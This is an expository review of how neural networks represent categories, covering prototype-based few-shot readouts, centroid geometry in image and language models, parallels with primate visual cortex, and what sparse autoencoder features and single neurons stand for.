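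These problems are worse in models trained on images with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP (2021). CLIP represents images and phrases as points in the same space, and recognises a zebra by how close the image's point is to the point for a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra". An experimenter can use one point for the name of the category, which resembles a prototype, or several points for phrases such as "black and white stripes" and "hooves", which resemble attributes. Either way, the captions may already have paired the word "zebra" with thousands of pictures of zebras. If so, the category is new only in that nobody supplied labelled examples for the test, and high accuracy is not evidence that the model inferred what a zebra looks like from a description. To find out which code transfers better in such a model, researchers would need to give both codes the same descriptions of categories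 that the captions never mentioned, such as objects invented for the experiment.

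## Class averages in trained networks and learning from a few examples

A system can learn a new category by averaging a few labelled photographs, but how well this works depends heavily on the representation space. Five photographs of zebras in different places and postures have little in common pixel by pixel, but a trained network may represent them as nearby points.

### Training a space for averages

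Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, trained networks specifically for this method. The network turns each image x into a point f(x). For each class k, the prototype cₖ is the mean of the points for its few labelled examples. A new image then belongs to class k with probability

exp(−‖f(x) − cₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − cⱼ‖²)

With only two classes, at squared distances of 1 and 3 from the image, the nearer class gets a probability of 0.88.

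Training imitates the final test. In each round, or episode, the procedure picks some classes at random, averages a few examples of each, and uses other examples as queries. It then adjusts the network to raise the probability of each query's correct class. The prototypes are discarded after each episode, so the trained network keeps the mapping f but stores no prototype for any of its training classes.

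In the main test, the network trained on 64 classes of small photographs and then sorted pictures from five new classes. It was right 49.4 per cent of the time with one labelled example per class and 68.2 per cent with five, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The best version of an earlier method, matching networks, scored 43.6 and 55.3 per cent. Matching networks compare a new image with each labelled example separately, as in exemplar theories. With one example per class the two methods are identical, so the six-point difference must come from other choices. Snell and colleagues found that it mattered a good deal to use squared distance instead of the angle between points, and to include more classes in each training episode than in the test.

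The same system can work from a description of a class, which a second network converts into a point that serves as the prototype. On photographs of 50 unseen bird species, this method was more accurate than the best earlier one, which had named 50.4 per cent correctly. A prototype code needs such a conversion for zero-shot recognition, and here the second network learns it.

### Four properties that predict few-shot accuracy

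Classifying images by prototype does not require special training. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) tested ResNet50, an image network already trained on 1,000 categories, on pairs drawn from 1,000 other categories, such as coatis and numbats, without training it further. Assigning each picture to the nearer of two prototypes was right 92.0 per cent of the time with one example per category and 98.6 per cent with five. These figures are not comparable with those of Snell and colleagues, because choosing between two categories is much easier than choosing among five. With five examples, the same method reached only 66 per cent on raw pixels and 56 per cent on an untrained copy of the network, so nearly all of the success came from what the network had learned about other categories.

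To explain why some pairs are easier than others, Sorscher and colleagues treat each category as a cloud of points around its centroid. For test images from category 1, with m labelled examples of each category, they define a signal-to-noise ratio whose main terms are

SNR = ½ [S + (R₂²/R₁² − 1)/m] / √(1/(mD) + O₂/m + O₁)

The predicted error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds this ratio. The formula depends on four properties of the clouds.

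- S is the squared distance between the two centroids, divided by R₁². Here R₁² is the average squared distance of category 1's members from their own centroid, and R₂² is the same for category 2.
- The term R₂²/R₁² − 1 is a bias that arises when one cloud is wider than the other.
- D is the effective number of dimensions in which category 1 varies. It is 50 if the variance is spread evenly over 50 perpendicular directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one.
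- O₁ and O₂ measure how much each category varies along the line between the centroids. O₁ is S multiplied by the share of category 1's variance that lies along that line.

The numerator follows from expected squared distances. A prototype averaged from m examples has an expected squared distance of R²/m from the true centroid. For a test image from category 1, the expected squared distance is therefore R₁² + R₁²/m to its own prototype and d² + R₁² + R₂²/m to the other, where d is the distance between the centroids. The difference is d² + (R₂² − R₁²)/m. If category 1 is much more variable than category 2, this can be negative with a single example, and most images of category 1 will then be closer to the wrong prototype. Sorscher and colleagues found pairs of categories where this happens. When the network's representations were used to tell prairie gentians from plumbago with one example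 of each, prairie gentians were identified correctly 87 per cent of the time but plumbago only 44 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

Higher dimension reduces the errors that come from basing a prototype on one example. Such a prototype contains all of that example's peculiarities, so a test image that happens to share them will seem too close, and one that reverses them will seem too far away. In a space with many directions of variation, two random deviations are nearly perpendicular, so this rarely matters. The following table gives the predicted errors for two equally wide categories with S = 0.6 and O₁ = O₂ = 0.012, so a fiftieth of each category's variance lies along the line between the centroids.

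| Labelled examples of each category | Error if D = 50 | Error if D = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6% | 26% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 9.9% |
| Unlimited | 0.3% | 0.3% |

With unlimited examples, dimension no longer matters, and only the variation of test images along the line between the centroids causes errors. A different linear readout can sometimes avoid even these errors. Suppose two categories have centroids at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the members of both vary only along the diagonal, lying at (t, t) and (2 + t, t). The prototype readout uses only the first coordinate and puts the boundary at 1. If t is normal with a standard deviation of 1, it misclassifies 16 per cent of members. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 0 for every member of one category and 2 for every member of the other, so a readout based on this difference makes no errors. Finding such a readout requires information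 about the spread of each category, and a few examples provide little. In the tests on ResNet50, a readout that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples did no better than prototypes until there were more than about eight examples per category.

With few examples, storing every example and choosing the nearest did worse than averaging them. It did better only when the number of examples exceeded roughly e^(d/10), where d is the number of directions of variation that Sorscher and colleagues kept in the data. This threshold is about seven examples for 20 directions and 55 for 40. Psychologists who found that people's answers fitted exemplar models often used artificial categories with few dimensions and many training items, which are the conditions that favor storing examples.

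Prototypes can also be made from the names of categories. Sorscher and colleagues took lists of numbers that represent words by which other words appear near them in a large collection of text, and found a rotation, shift and overall scaling that best matched the names of the 1,000 familiar categories to their centroids. Applying the same transformation to the names of new categories gave prototypes that classified images correctly 93.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than prototypes based on one photograph each. The prototypes made from names lay further from the true centroids than single photographs did, but the lines between them ran in directions in which the categories varied less. A prototype readout can therefore recognise something without an example or a list of attributes, provided that the numbers derived from text for its name are already close to those for the names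 of similar things.

### The same measurements in visual cortex

Sorscher and colleagues applied the formula to another team's recordings from macaques viewing 64 computer-generated objects. With five examples per object, prototypes built from 168 recording sites in the inferotemporal cortex averaged 84 per cent accuracy. Prototypes from V4, an earlier visual area, averaged 69 per cent, and those from a simulation of the primary visual cortex did little better than chance. On the same pictures, ResNet50 reached 93 per cent and the older network AlexNet 80 per cent. The formula predicted the errors for individual pairs of objects well in both the monkeys and the networks.

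The brain and the networks achieved these results in different ways. The number of dimensions grew sharply in the networks' early layers and shrank in the later ones, whereas in the monkeys it fell from the simulated primary visual cortex to V4 and then rose. Greater distances between centroids compensated for V4's low dimensionality.

Human brain scans show a similar contrast. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that differences in accuracy between visual areas came mainly from the distance between centroids, whereas in most layers of deep networks they came from dimension. To remove measurement noise and test about a million pairs of concepts, St-Yves and colleagues first used activity predicted by a network trained on the scans, so that part of the evidence depends on how accurate the predictions are. *Neural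 Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* extends the theory to the language model Llama-3-8B and reports patterns across its layers that are specific to language models.

### Variation that affects the decision

The prototype readout ignores variation at right angles to the line between two centroids once it has enough examples. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, show that training without labels mostly reduces the variation along that line. For a pair of classes they define

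Ṽ = (variance of a class along the line between the centroids) / (squared distance between the centroids)

and compare it with V, which adds up the variance of both classes in every direction before dividing by the same squared distance. In the example with S = 0.6, Ṽ is 0.033 and V is 3.3, a hundred times as large. Judged by V, the classes overlap hopelessly, yet the error with unlimited examples is only 0.3 per cent.

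Luthra and colleagues trained four kinds of network on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories without using the labels. Ṽ started between about 0.5 and 2 and fell during training to between about 0.03 and 0.13. V fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while.

They also prove that, with unlimited examples, the chance of mistaking one class for the other is at most 4Ṽ, whatever the shape of the clouds, and that no smaller multiple of Ṽ would always hold. With fewer examples, the limit includes further terms that depend on V and shrink as examples are added. For Ṽ = 0.033 the limit is 13 per cent, far above the 0.3 per cent for a bell-shaped cloud, because it must also cover clouds with as many points as possible just across the boundary. In tests on random pairs of classes, the limit followed the actual error much more closely than an earlier one, which had stayed above 50 per cent,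 too high to be informative. Most of the networks in these tests had already trained, without labels, on the ImageNet photographs from which the test classes came.

Suppose a set of images varies independently in colour and shape, so that each colour occurs equally often with each shape. Averaging the red images and the blue images gives two centroids, and the line between them is a colour axis. A shape axis can be found in the same way. If the two axes were not perpendicular, changing an image's shape would also move it along the colour axis, which would increase the variation among red images along that axis. The axes must therefore be close to perpendicular when this variation is small. With two colours, two shapes and equal distances between the centroids, the cosine of the angle between the axes is at most 2√Ṽ. For Ṽ = 0.01, the cosine is at most 0.2, so the angle is at least 78 degrees.

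Luthra and colleagues tested this on small synthetic images that varied in colour, background, shape and size. The axes for different properties overlapped considerably before training, but most were close to perpendicular after training without labels. The class averages had therefore recovered something close to a set of attributes, although the readout always worked by comparison with prototypes.

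### Centroid scores in 36 networks

Recognition often involves choosing among hundreds of classes. Avidan and colleagues studied this case with the projection scores described at the start. They first rescaled every coordinate to have an average of zero and the same spread, so the leopard centroid, for example, points from the average input towards the average leopard. They then scaled each centroid to length one and assigned each input to the class with the highest score, which is the class whose centroid makes the smallest angle with the input.

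The 36 networks include 15 for images, 14 language models that predict the next word, four that fill in a masked word, and three for sound. The classes were 1,000 ImageNet categories, 320 words from simple children's stories and 310 kinds of sound. These classes were not new in the way the classes in the few-shot tests were, because each centroid came from hundreds of labelled examples or more, and some of the image networks had been trained on the same ImageNet labels.

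Three quantities describe the geometry for a given class.

- R is the typical distance of its members from their centroid, divided by the centroid's distance from the average input.
- σᵣ² is the share of the variation within the class that lies along the centroid direction of another class r. For the class's own centroid the symbol is σₖ².
- gᵣ is the cosine of the angle between the class's own centroid and that of r.

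The main example is DINOv3 7B, an image network with seven billion parameters that learned without labels. Because it has 4,096 coordinates, errors would appear only when R reached about 20 if the variation within each class pointed in random directions. The actual values of R ranged from 0.4 to 4.3, well below that level, yet accuracy was only 85.5 per cent. R also did not explain which classes were difficult. Among the 89 classes with R between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy ranged from 61.8 to 99.6 per cent.

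To find the cause, Avidan and colleagues rotated each class's deviations from its centroid together in a random direction. This left the centroids, the spread of each class and the distances between its members unchanged, but destroyed any alignment between the variation and the centroids. Accuracy rose from 85.5 to 100 per cent, and to at least 99.9 per cent in the other networks for which they report the test in detail.

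The averages for DINOv3 7B show why the effect is so large. R is 1.5, and for the rival with the most variation along its centroid direction, σᵣ is 0.12, σₖ is about 0.24 and gᵣ is 0.29. If the true centroid has length 1, an image scores on average 1 for its own class and 0.29 for this rival, a gap of 0.71. The gap has a standard deviation of 0.40 across images, so its average is less than two standard deviations above zero. After the rotation, each direction has about 1/4,096 of the variation, and the standard deviation of the gap drops to 0.028. The average gap is then about 25 standard deviations above zero, so almost no errors remain.

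Part of this result is true by construction. The scores depend only on an input's projections onto the centroids, so only variation along those directions can cause an error. The rotation adds evidence that a trained network has far more of its variation along those directions than expected by chance, and that the total spread of a class poorly predicts how often the readout will fail. The rotated points may not correspond to any possible photograph, so the test doesn't provide a method for improving a network.

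Much of the alignment is with the class's own centroid. Some leopards look more like the average leopard than others do, and their scores vary accordingly. Average accuracy was 87.4 per cent in the 930 of 1,000 classes where this variation exceeded the variation along every rival direction, and 60.1 per cent in the other 70. When the researchers magnified the deviations without limit, so that the centroids no longer contributed, accuracy levelled off at 39 per cent instead of falling to the 0.1 per cent expected by chance. In this test, an image that deviates towards its own centroid is still classified correctly, while one that deviates away from it usually isn't.

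### A handful of rivals

Only a few of the other 999 classes are likely to be confused with any given class. Avidan and colleagues ranked the other classes by σᵣ and classified each image using only its own class and the top six. Accuracy was within three percentage points of the accuracy with all 1,000 classes. It was within two points with the top 12 and within one point with the top 37.

The researchers also recorded each image's rival, the wrong class that scored highest. On average, the roughly 1,300 images of a class had 67 different rivals, but 14.4 of them covered 90 per cent of the images, and the most common one covered more than half. Rivals were less concentrated in the three next-word models with published counts, where covering 90 per cent took between 32 and 36 of the 320 words.

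The word "sparse" in the paper's title refers to these rivals. Each image still has a score for every centroid, and most are nonzero, so the scores don't form a sparse code. A small set of scores, which varies by class, is enough to predict the errors.

Many of the rivals make sense. The leopard's rivals are the snow leopard, jaguar, cheetah, impala and tusker, and the rivals of the word "forest" include "park" and "garden". Others are things that appear alongside the labelled object. One of the king crab's top rivals is "plate", and one of the flute's is "stage". Images of king crabs therefore vary in how much they resemble pictures of plates, presumably because some show the crab served as food. A centroid summarises everything that its labelled images tend to contain, including the surroundings.

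### Predicting accuracy class by class

From these measurements, Avidan and colleagues derive a formula for the accuracy of class k:

accuracy = average over z of ∏ᵣ Φ([(σₖ − ρᵣσᵣ)z + (1 − gᵣ)/R] / [σᵣ√(1 − ρᵣ²)])

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which an input lies above or below the class average along its own class's centroid, and it is assumed to follow a normal distribution. Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u, and ρᵣ is the correlation between an input's deviations along its own class's centroid and along the rival's. For a fixed z, each factor is the chance that one rival scores lower than the true class. The formula multiplies these chances and then averages the product over z. Multiplying them assumes that rivals vary independently once z is known. The researchers use the top 20 rivals.

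With one rival class, the predicted accuracy is the probability that the gap between the two scores is positive. For the averages given above, the gap is 1.8 standard deviations, which gives a predicted error of 3.7 per cent. Additional rival classes increase this error.

Uncorrected, the formula overestimates average accuracy across the 36 networks, predicting 73.4 per cent when the actual figure is 67.2 per cent. This happens because extreme deviations are more common than a normal distribution predicts, and one rival with an unusually high score is enough to cause an error. To correct for this, Avidan and colleagues multiply R by a factor λ, chosen once for each network to bring the predicted class accuracies as close as possible to the measured ones. For DINOv3 7B, λ is 1.32, which raises the predicted error from the single rival in the example to 8.7 per cent. Across all the networks,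 λ ranges from about 1.06 to 1.34 and has a correlation of 0.90 with a separate measure of how heavy the tails are.

The researchers fit λ to the measured accuracies, so the good match in the average (67.7 per cent predicted) is weak evidence for the theory. The differences between classes are a better test, because one fitted number per network can't account for hundreds of them. The correlation between predicted and measured class accuracies averaged 0.95, and the typical error was about six percentage points. The formula's other inputs come from the same labelled data as the accuracies, so it explains errors on classes already labelled and measured but doesn't forecast errors on unlabelled ones.

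### What changes in larger networks

The measurements rule out more compact classes as a general explanation for why larger networks are more accurate. In the table, σₖ/σᵣ and gᵣ refer to each class's hardest rival, and all values are averages over classes.

| Network | Parameters | R | σₖ/σᵣ | gᵣ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-S | 21 million | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.57 | 70.6% |
| DINOv3 ViT-H+ | 840 million | 1.29 | 1.59 | 0.24 | 85.5% |
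| DINOv3 ViT-7B | 7 billion | 1.50 | 2.01 | 0.29 | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 1.98 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 2.12 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 2.20 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 56.6% |

In the Qwen3 language models, classes became slightly more spread out as the models grew, while accuracy rose by 16 points. In both the Qwen3 and DINOv3 families, the variation shifted from the direction of the hardest competing class towards the class's own direction, and the angles between centroids grew. The ratio of the average gap between the two scores to the gap's standard deviation combines these changes. From the smallest to the largest model, this ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.8 in DINOv3 and from 1.0 to 1.2 in Qwen3.

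The language figures also depend on the task and the layer. A story often allows several next words, so no representation could always identify the right one. In Qwen3-32B the centroids worked best three layers before the end, and their accuracy at the final layer was only 47.0 per cent.

### Averages compared with trained readouts

A centroid readout would be of limited interest if ordinary readouts worked quite differently, so Avidan and colleagues trained a linear readout on 90 per cent of the data for each network and compared it with the centroid readout on the rest. The correlation in the table measures how closely the two readouts agreed on which classes were easy.

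| Networks | Advantage of the trained readout | Correlation across classes |
|---|---|---|
| Images (15) | 4.7 points | 0.87 |
| Next word (14) | 6.3 points | 0.76 |
| Sound (3) | 8.8 points | 0.82 |
| Masked word (4) | 12.1 points | 0.58 |

For images, the class averages contain most of the information a trained readout uses. For masked words, they leave out a good deal, and the researchers don't know what else the trained readout uses. It may use variation like that in the diagonal example, since it can subtract a disturbance that affects several coordinates together, which a readout made of averages can't do. In these models, the centroid theory is at best a partial explanation of linear classification.

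### Prototype readouts and prototype units

All of these studies compute class averages from the activity of a whole population and compare inputs with those averages outside the network, so they are evidence about prototype readouts. A prototype unit would have to make the comparison itself, and a population can support an excellent prototype readout without containing any such units.

The eight animals provide an example. Measured from the average of all eight and rescaled, each attribute is 1 when present and −1 when absent, so the zebra is at (1, 1, −1). Its centroid score is then

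(striped + large − winged) / √3

Apart from the constant, this is the same readout that identified the zebra from three attribute units. We can describe the sum as a projection onto the average zebra or as a count of its attributes, and no unit in the code represents zebras.

Attribute units can also make members of one class vary towards the centroid of a rival class. If a zebra's stripes are faint enough to put it at (0, 1, −1), its zebra score drops to 1.15 and its horse score rises to 1.15. Variation in one attribute has moved it away from the zebra centroid and towards the horse centroid, which differs only in stripes. Leopards that vary towards the jaguar centroid may likewise differ in how clearly their spots show, or in some other property that the two cats share to different degrees.

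*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023) gives further reason not to treat successful few-shot learning as a sign of prototype units. Networks that learned several tasks at once developed the kind of abstract geometry found in the hippocampus, and this geometry also let them learn from few examples.

Even a unit added to carry out a prototype readout need not be a prototype unit. Sorscher and colleagues propose that one neuron could learn to tell coatis from numbats by setting its weights to the difference between the two prototypes. Its input would keep growing as an animal became more coati-like than the average coati, so the neuron would be tuned to a direction. The class probabilities in prototypical networks behave the same way, even though they are computed from distances to prototypes. If two prototypes are at 0 and 2 on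 a line, an input at 2 belongs to the second class with probability 0.98, and an input at 4 with probability above 0.9999. The response of a Gaussian unit centered at 2 with the same exponent, exp(−‖x − c‖²), would fall from 1 at the first input to 0.02 at the second.

More measurements of this kind wouldn't settle the matter because, like the test of cross-condition generalisation, they can't distinguish attribute units from a rotated, mixed code. Both codes would have the same few-shot accuracy, the same rivals and the same values in the formulas of Sorscher, Luthra, Avidan and their colleagues, as long as nobody rescaled the coordinates separately after the rotation.

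## What sparse autoencoder features stand for

Measurements of a whole population cannot identify its units, so researchers who want to explain a trained network part by part need a way to choose them. Many use sparse autoencoders, which learn candidate units from the network's activity. An autoencoder's design fixes the form of these units before training, and its training influences what they represent.

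### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder takes the activity x of one layer and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which computes the activities f of the learned features, and the second is the decoder, which rebuilds the input as x̂. Each feature therefore has two vectors: a row of W_enc, which determines when the feature is active, and a column of W_dec, which it adds to the reconstruction. In the simplest design, σ sets negative values to zero. A TopK autoencoder also sets all but the k largest values to zero.

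Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where S penalises activity, often by adding up the activities of all features. Olshausen and Field's procedure makes the same trade between accuracy and sparseness, but its units compete until they settle, whereas an autoencoder computes all its activities in one step.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, describe the assumptions behind this design, which together make up the "linear representation hypothesis". A network represents each concept as a single direction, combines concepts by adding their directions, and has only a few concepts active at once. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, additivity is the deeper assumption, because most methods could adapt if some concepts needed several dimensions, but researchers would have to start again if representations didn't combine linearly.

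With the simplest σ, each feature computes max(0, w·x − b), the formula for an attribute unit. This formula makes every feature direction-tuned, so finding direction-tuned features in an autoencoder is not evidence that the network itself uses such units. In a TopK autoencoder, however, a feature with a positive score stays inactive if k others score higher. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, call this "rank interference" and note that it can split a feature's active region into separate pieces.

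It is still an open question what sparse autoencoder features represent. Hindupur and colleagues mention features that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, to sycophantic phrases and to Hebrew script. The Golden Gate Bridge feature represents one particular thing, while the other two represent properties that many texts share.

### Why a general feature falls silent

What a feature stands for also depends on the size of the autoencoder. A small autoencoder may have a single feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it does little harm to interpretation as long as the narrower features are easy to recognise. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l, which together cover the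 letter.

They also identified a more troublesome effect, feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to some of the inputs it seems to represent. Suppose a network represents stripes by the direction s and a zebra's other distinguishing properties by the direction z, where s and z are perpendicular unit vectors. If we ignore the tiger's other properties, a tiger is at s and a zebra is at s + z. Two different pairs of features can reconstruct both vectors perfectly.

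| | Readable pair | Absorbed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder of the "striped" feature | s | s − z |
| Encoder of the "zebra" feature | z | 1.41z |
| Decoder of the "striped" feature | s | s |
| Decoder of the "zebra" feature | z | 0.71(s + z) |
| Activities for a tiger | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activities for a zebra | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

The absorbed pair represents a zebra with one active feature instead of two, which lowers the sum of activities from 2 to 1.41, so the penalty favours it. Its "striped" feature is active for tigers but not for zebras, because the "zebra" feature already represents the stripes.

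Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a simulation with four true features in a 50-dimensional space. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them exactly. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the autoencoder's unit for the general feature stopped firing in the presence of the specific feature, and the unit for the specific feature absorbed the general feature's direction. The two features that remained independent were unaffected.

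They then looked for absorption in language models, using the first letter of a word as the general property. In one autoencoder for the model Gemma-2-2B, a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S" was inactive for the word "short", while a feature for "short" itself was active. The "short" feature's decoder direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature eliminated most of its effect on the model's spelling, which shows that the model was using the absorbed information.

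Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general features are completely inactive and one other feature has by far the largest effect.

Absorption moves content from the feature for a shared property to the feature for a particular item, without changing the network itself. A dictionary with features for zebras, tigers and wasps is therefore weak evidence that the network stores each animal as a whole. The sparsity penalty could have produced these features even if the network represents stripes the same way for all three.

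### Taking "Einstein" apart

The sparsity penalty can also merge properties that occur independently. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of shapes that can be red, green or blue, and square, round or triangular. Six features can describe these shapes, with two active for each. A larger autoencoder can have nine features, one for each combination, with only one active for each shape. Using one "blue square" feature is sparser than using "blue" and "square" together, although the network may represent colour and shape separately.

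To see whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions in the decoder of an autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 Small. The second autoencoder was trained to reconstruct each direction as a sparse sum drawn from 2,304 more general features, and it used about four per direction on average. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

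The second-level features explained 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. A language model was also given descriptions of the second-level features active in a first-level feature and asked to pick that first-level feature's description from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This test was fairly easy, because the four wrong descriptions belonged to random features. The descriptions of second-level features also drew on the first-level features in which they were active, which could include the one being tested.

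The result resembles the zebra centroid, which we can describe as one direction or as a sum of attributes. A feature may respond almost exclusively to Einstein even though its direction is made up largely of properties he shares with other people. The test doesn't show that "Einstein" is only a list of attributes, because the remaining 45 per cent of the variance could include something specific to each feature as well as the second autoencoder's errors.

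Choosing a smaller dictionary doesn't reliably produce a complete set of attributes either. When Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of 768 and 1,536 features, they found 657 features in the larger one without a close counterpart in the smaller one, including one that was active for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstructions, so they carried information it had missed. Because small dictionaries miss information and large ones combine attributes, Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

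If specific features are sums of shared attributes, pairs of features that differ in the same attribute should be separated by the same step. The step from "man" to "woman", for example, should match the step from "king" to "queen". Li and colleagues searched autoencoder features for the parallelograms that such matching steps would form, and at first found mostly noise. In the language model's own activity, irrelevant properties such as word length had obscured the pattern, which became much clearer once the researchers removed them. The step from Austria to Vienna, for example, then ran nearly parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. This supports shared directions in the model, but it is weaker evidence about autoencoder features.

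### An encoder that uses distances

Hindupur and colleagues changed the encoder instead of the size of the dictionary. Their autoencoder, SpaDE, has a learned prototype pᵢ for each feature and computes

f = sparsemax(−λ‖x − p₁‖², −λ‖x − p₂‖², …)

Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the remaining values add up to 1. For squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 3, with λ = 1, the activities are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. SpaDE's features can therefore be exactly zero, unlike Gaussian units, and the number of active features can vary between inputs.

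Hindupur and colleagues tested SpaDE on four kinds of data. They used the F1 score to measure how well single features matched a concept. The score is 1 only if a feature is active for every example of the concept and for nothing else.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Clusters in two dimensions, some surrounded by others | On a surrounded cluster, SpaDE's best feature scored 1.0. Ordinary features scored no more than 0.5. |
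| Clusters that varied in 6 to 126 dimensions | SpaDE used more features for clusters with more dimensions. TopK always used k, and did poorly when a cluster had more than k dimensions. |
| A small language model trained on an artificial grammar | SpaDE had a feature that scored 1.0 for each part of speech. Ordinary features scored lower. |
| An image network's responses to ten classes of photograph | SpaDE's best features scored highest in every class, with perfect scores for a few, such as the French horn. |

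These tests suit prototypes because the concepts were clusters, parts of speech or classes, and each input was supposed to belong to only one. None of the tests measured how well a feature represented a property such as "striped" across several classes. Hindupur and colleagues note that overlapping concepts may behave differently, and warn that SpaDE can produce overly specialised features if its codes are made too sparse. But on the photographs, some of SpaDE's features responded to parts such as eyes, ears and snouts, so a distance-based encoder doesn't always learn whole objects.

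SpaDE's features are also less local than the formula suggests, because a feature is locally tuned only if other prototypes surround it. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of sparsemax, so SpaDE ranks its features by a projection and a bias, as a nearest-prototype readout does, and any local tuning comes from competition between features. For example, with prototypes at 0 and 1 on a line and λ = 1, an input at 3 gives the second feature an activity of 1, the same as an input at its prototype. A Gaussian unit centred at 1 with σ = 1 would have dropped to 0.14. If SpaDE had a third prototype at 2, the third feature would have an activity of 1 and the second would drop to zero.

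### Concepts as regions

Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of examples, not as a direction or a point, and ask which sets a feature can pick out. A single ordinary feature can separate a concept's examples from all others only if a flat boundary fits between them. Several features can separate more concepts if a concept counts as present only when all of them are active. Each feature excludes some of the other examples, and together they can exclude all of them if and only if the smallest convex region around the concept's examples contains no others.

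On a line with mice at 0, cats at 1 and tigers at 2, isolating the cats takes two features, such as one that is active above 0.5 and another that is active below 1.5. Direction-tuned features can therefore jointly mark out the kind of closed region that a prototype unit covers on its own, but they need at least d + 1 boundaries to enclose a region in d dimensions. Fitting the region closely also takes many more features when there are many dimensions. In the error bound that Zhang and colleagues derive for smooth regions, doubling the number of features cuts the avoidable error by 75 per cent in two dimensions but by only 13 per cent in eleven.

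These results show that a network could represent "zebra" locally even though each feature is tuned to a direction, but they don't show what training will find. Looking at one feature at a time would miss this local representation.

### Curves and blocks

Continuous concepts raise a similar problem. Besides tiling a curve of temperatures, features can "capture" it, with the same small group reconstructing every point. Bhalla and colleagues find that real autoencoders often mix the two, so it is hard to see the concept's shape from any one feature. They suggest that curved concepts may also explain why two training runs on the same network produce different features, since the same curve can be divided in many ways.

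Bhalla and colleagues find the groups by looking at which features are active together. Features that jointly capture a concept tend to be active together, whereas tiles tend to exclude one another. Similarity between the features' directions is not always enough to find such a group.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build the groups into the autoencoder. Their block-sparse version divides the features into blocks and minimises, in its ideal form,

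½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

Using several features in the same block is penalized no more than using one. A block of two features is enough to represent the days of the week arranged in a circle. The length of the pair's activity vector indicates how strongly "day of the week" is present, and its angle indicates which day. The choice of axes inside the block doesn't matter, so the unit of meaning is the whole block.

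Fel and colleagues tested the method on artificial data made by adding together points from a few known curves and surfaces. Three versions of it recovered 93 to 97 per cent of each component's variance, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK autoencoder. The data had exactly the structure that the method assumes, so the comparison favoured it. On DINOv3, the blocks also gave more compact descriptions than single features did, and most of the concepts they found had two to four dimensions. In the older image network InceptionV1, well-known neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle read from one continuous curve of representations.

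A block combines the two views of what a unit represents. Its overall strength behaves like an attribute that many inputs can share, such as "contains a curve". The position inside the block carries information that would otherwise be spread across a set of tiles or prototypes.

### Back to single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed to be poor units of analysis. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The usual explanation was "superposition", in which a network with more concepts than neurons has to spread unrelated concepts over the same neurons.

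In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a late 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata challenges this, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have one main function when their positive and negative activity is counted separately.

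*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both when a prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but has a single meaning when judged by its output. The finding is therefore compatible with the older observation that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

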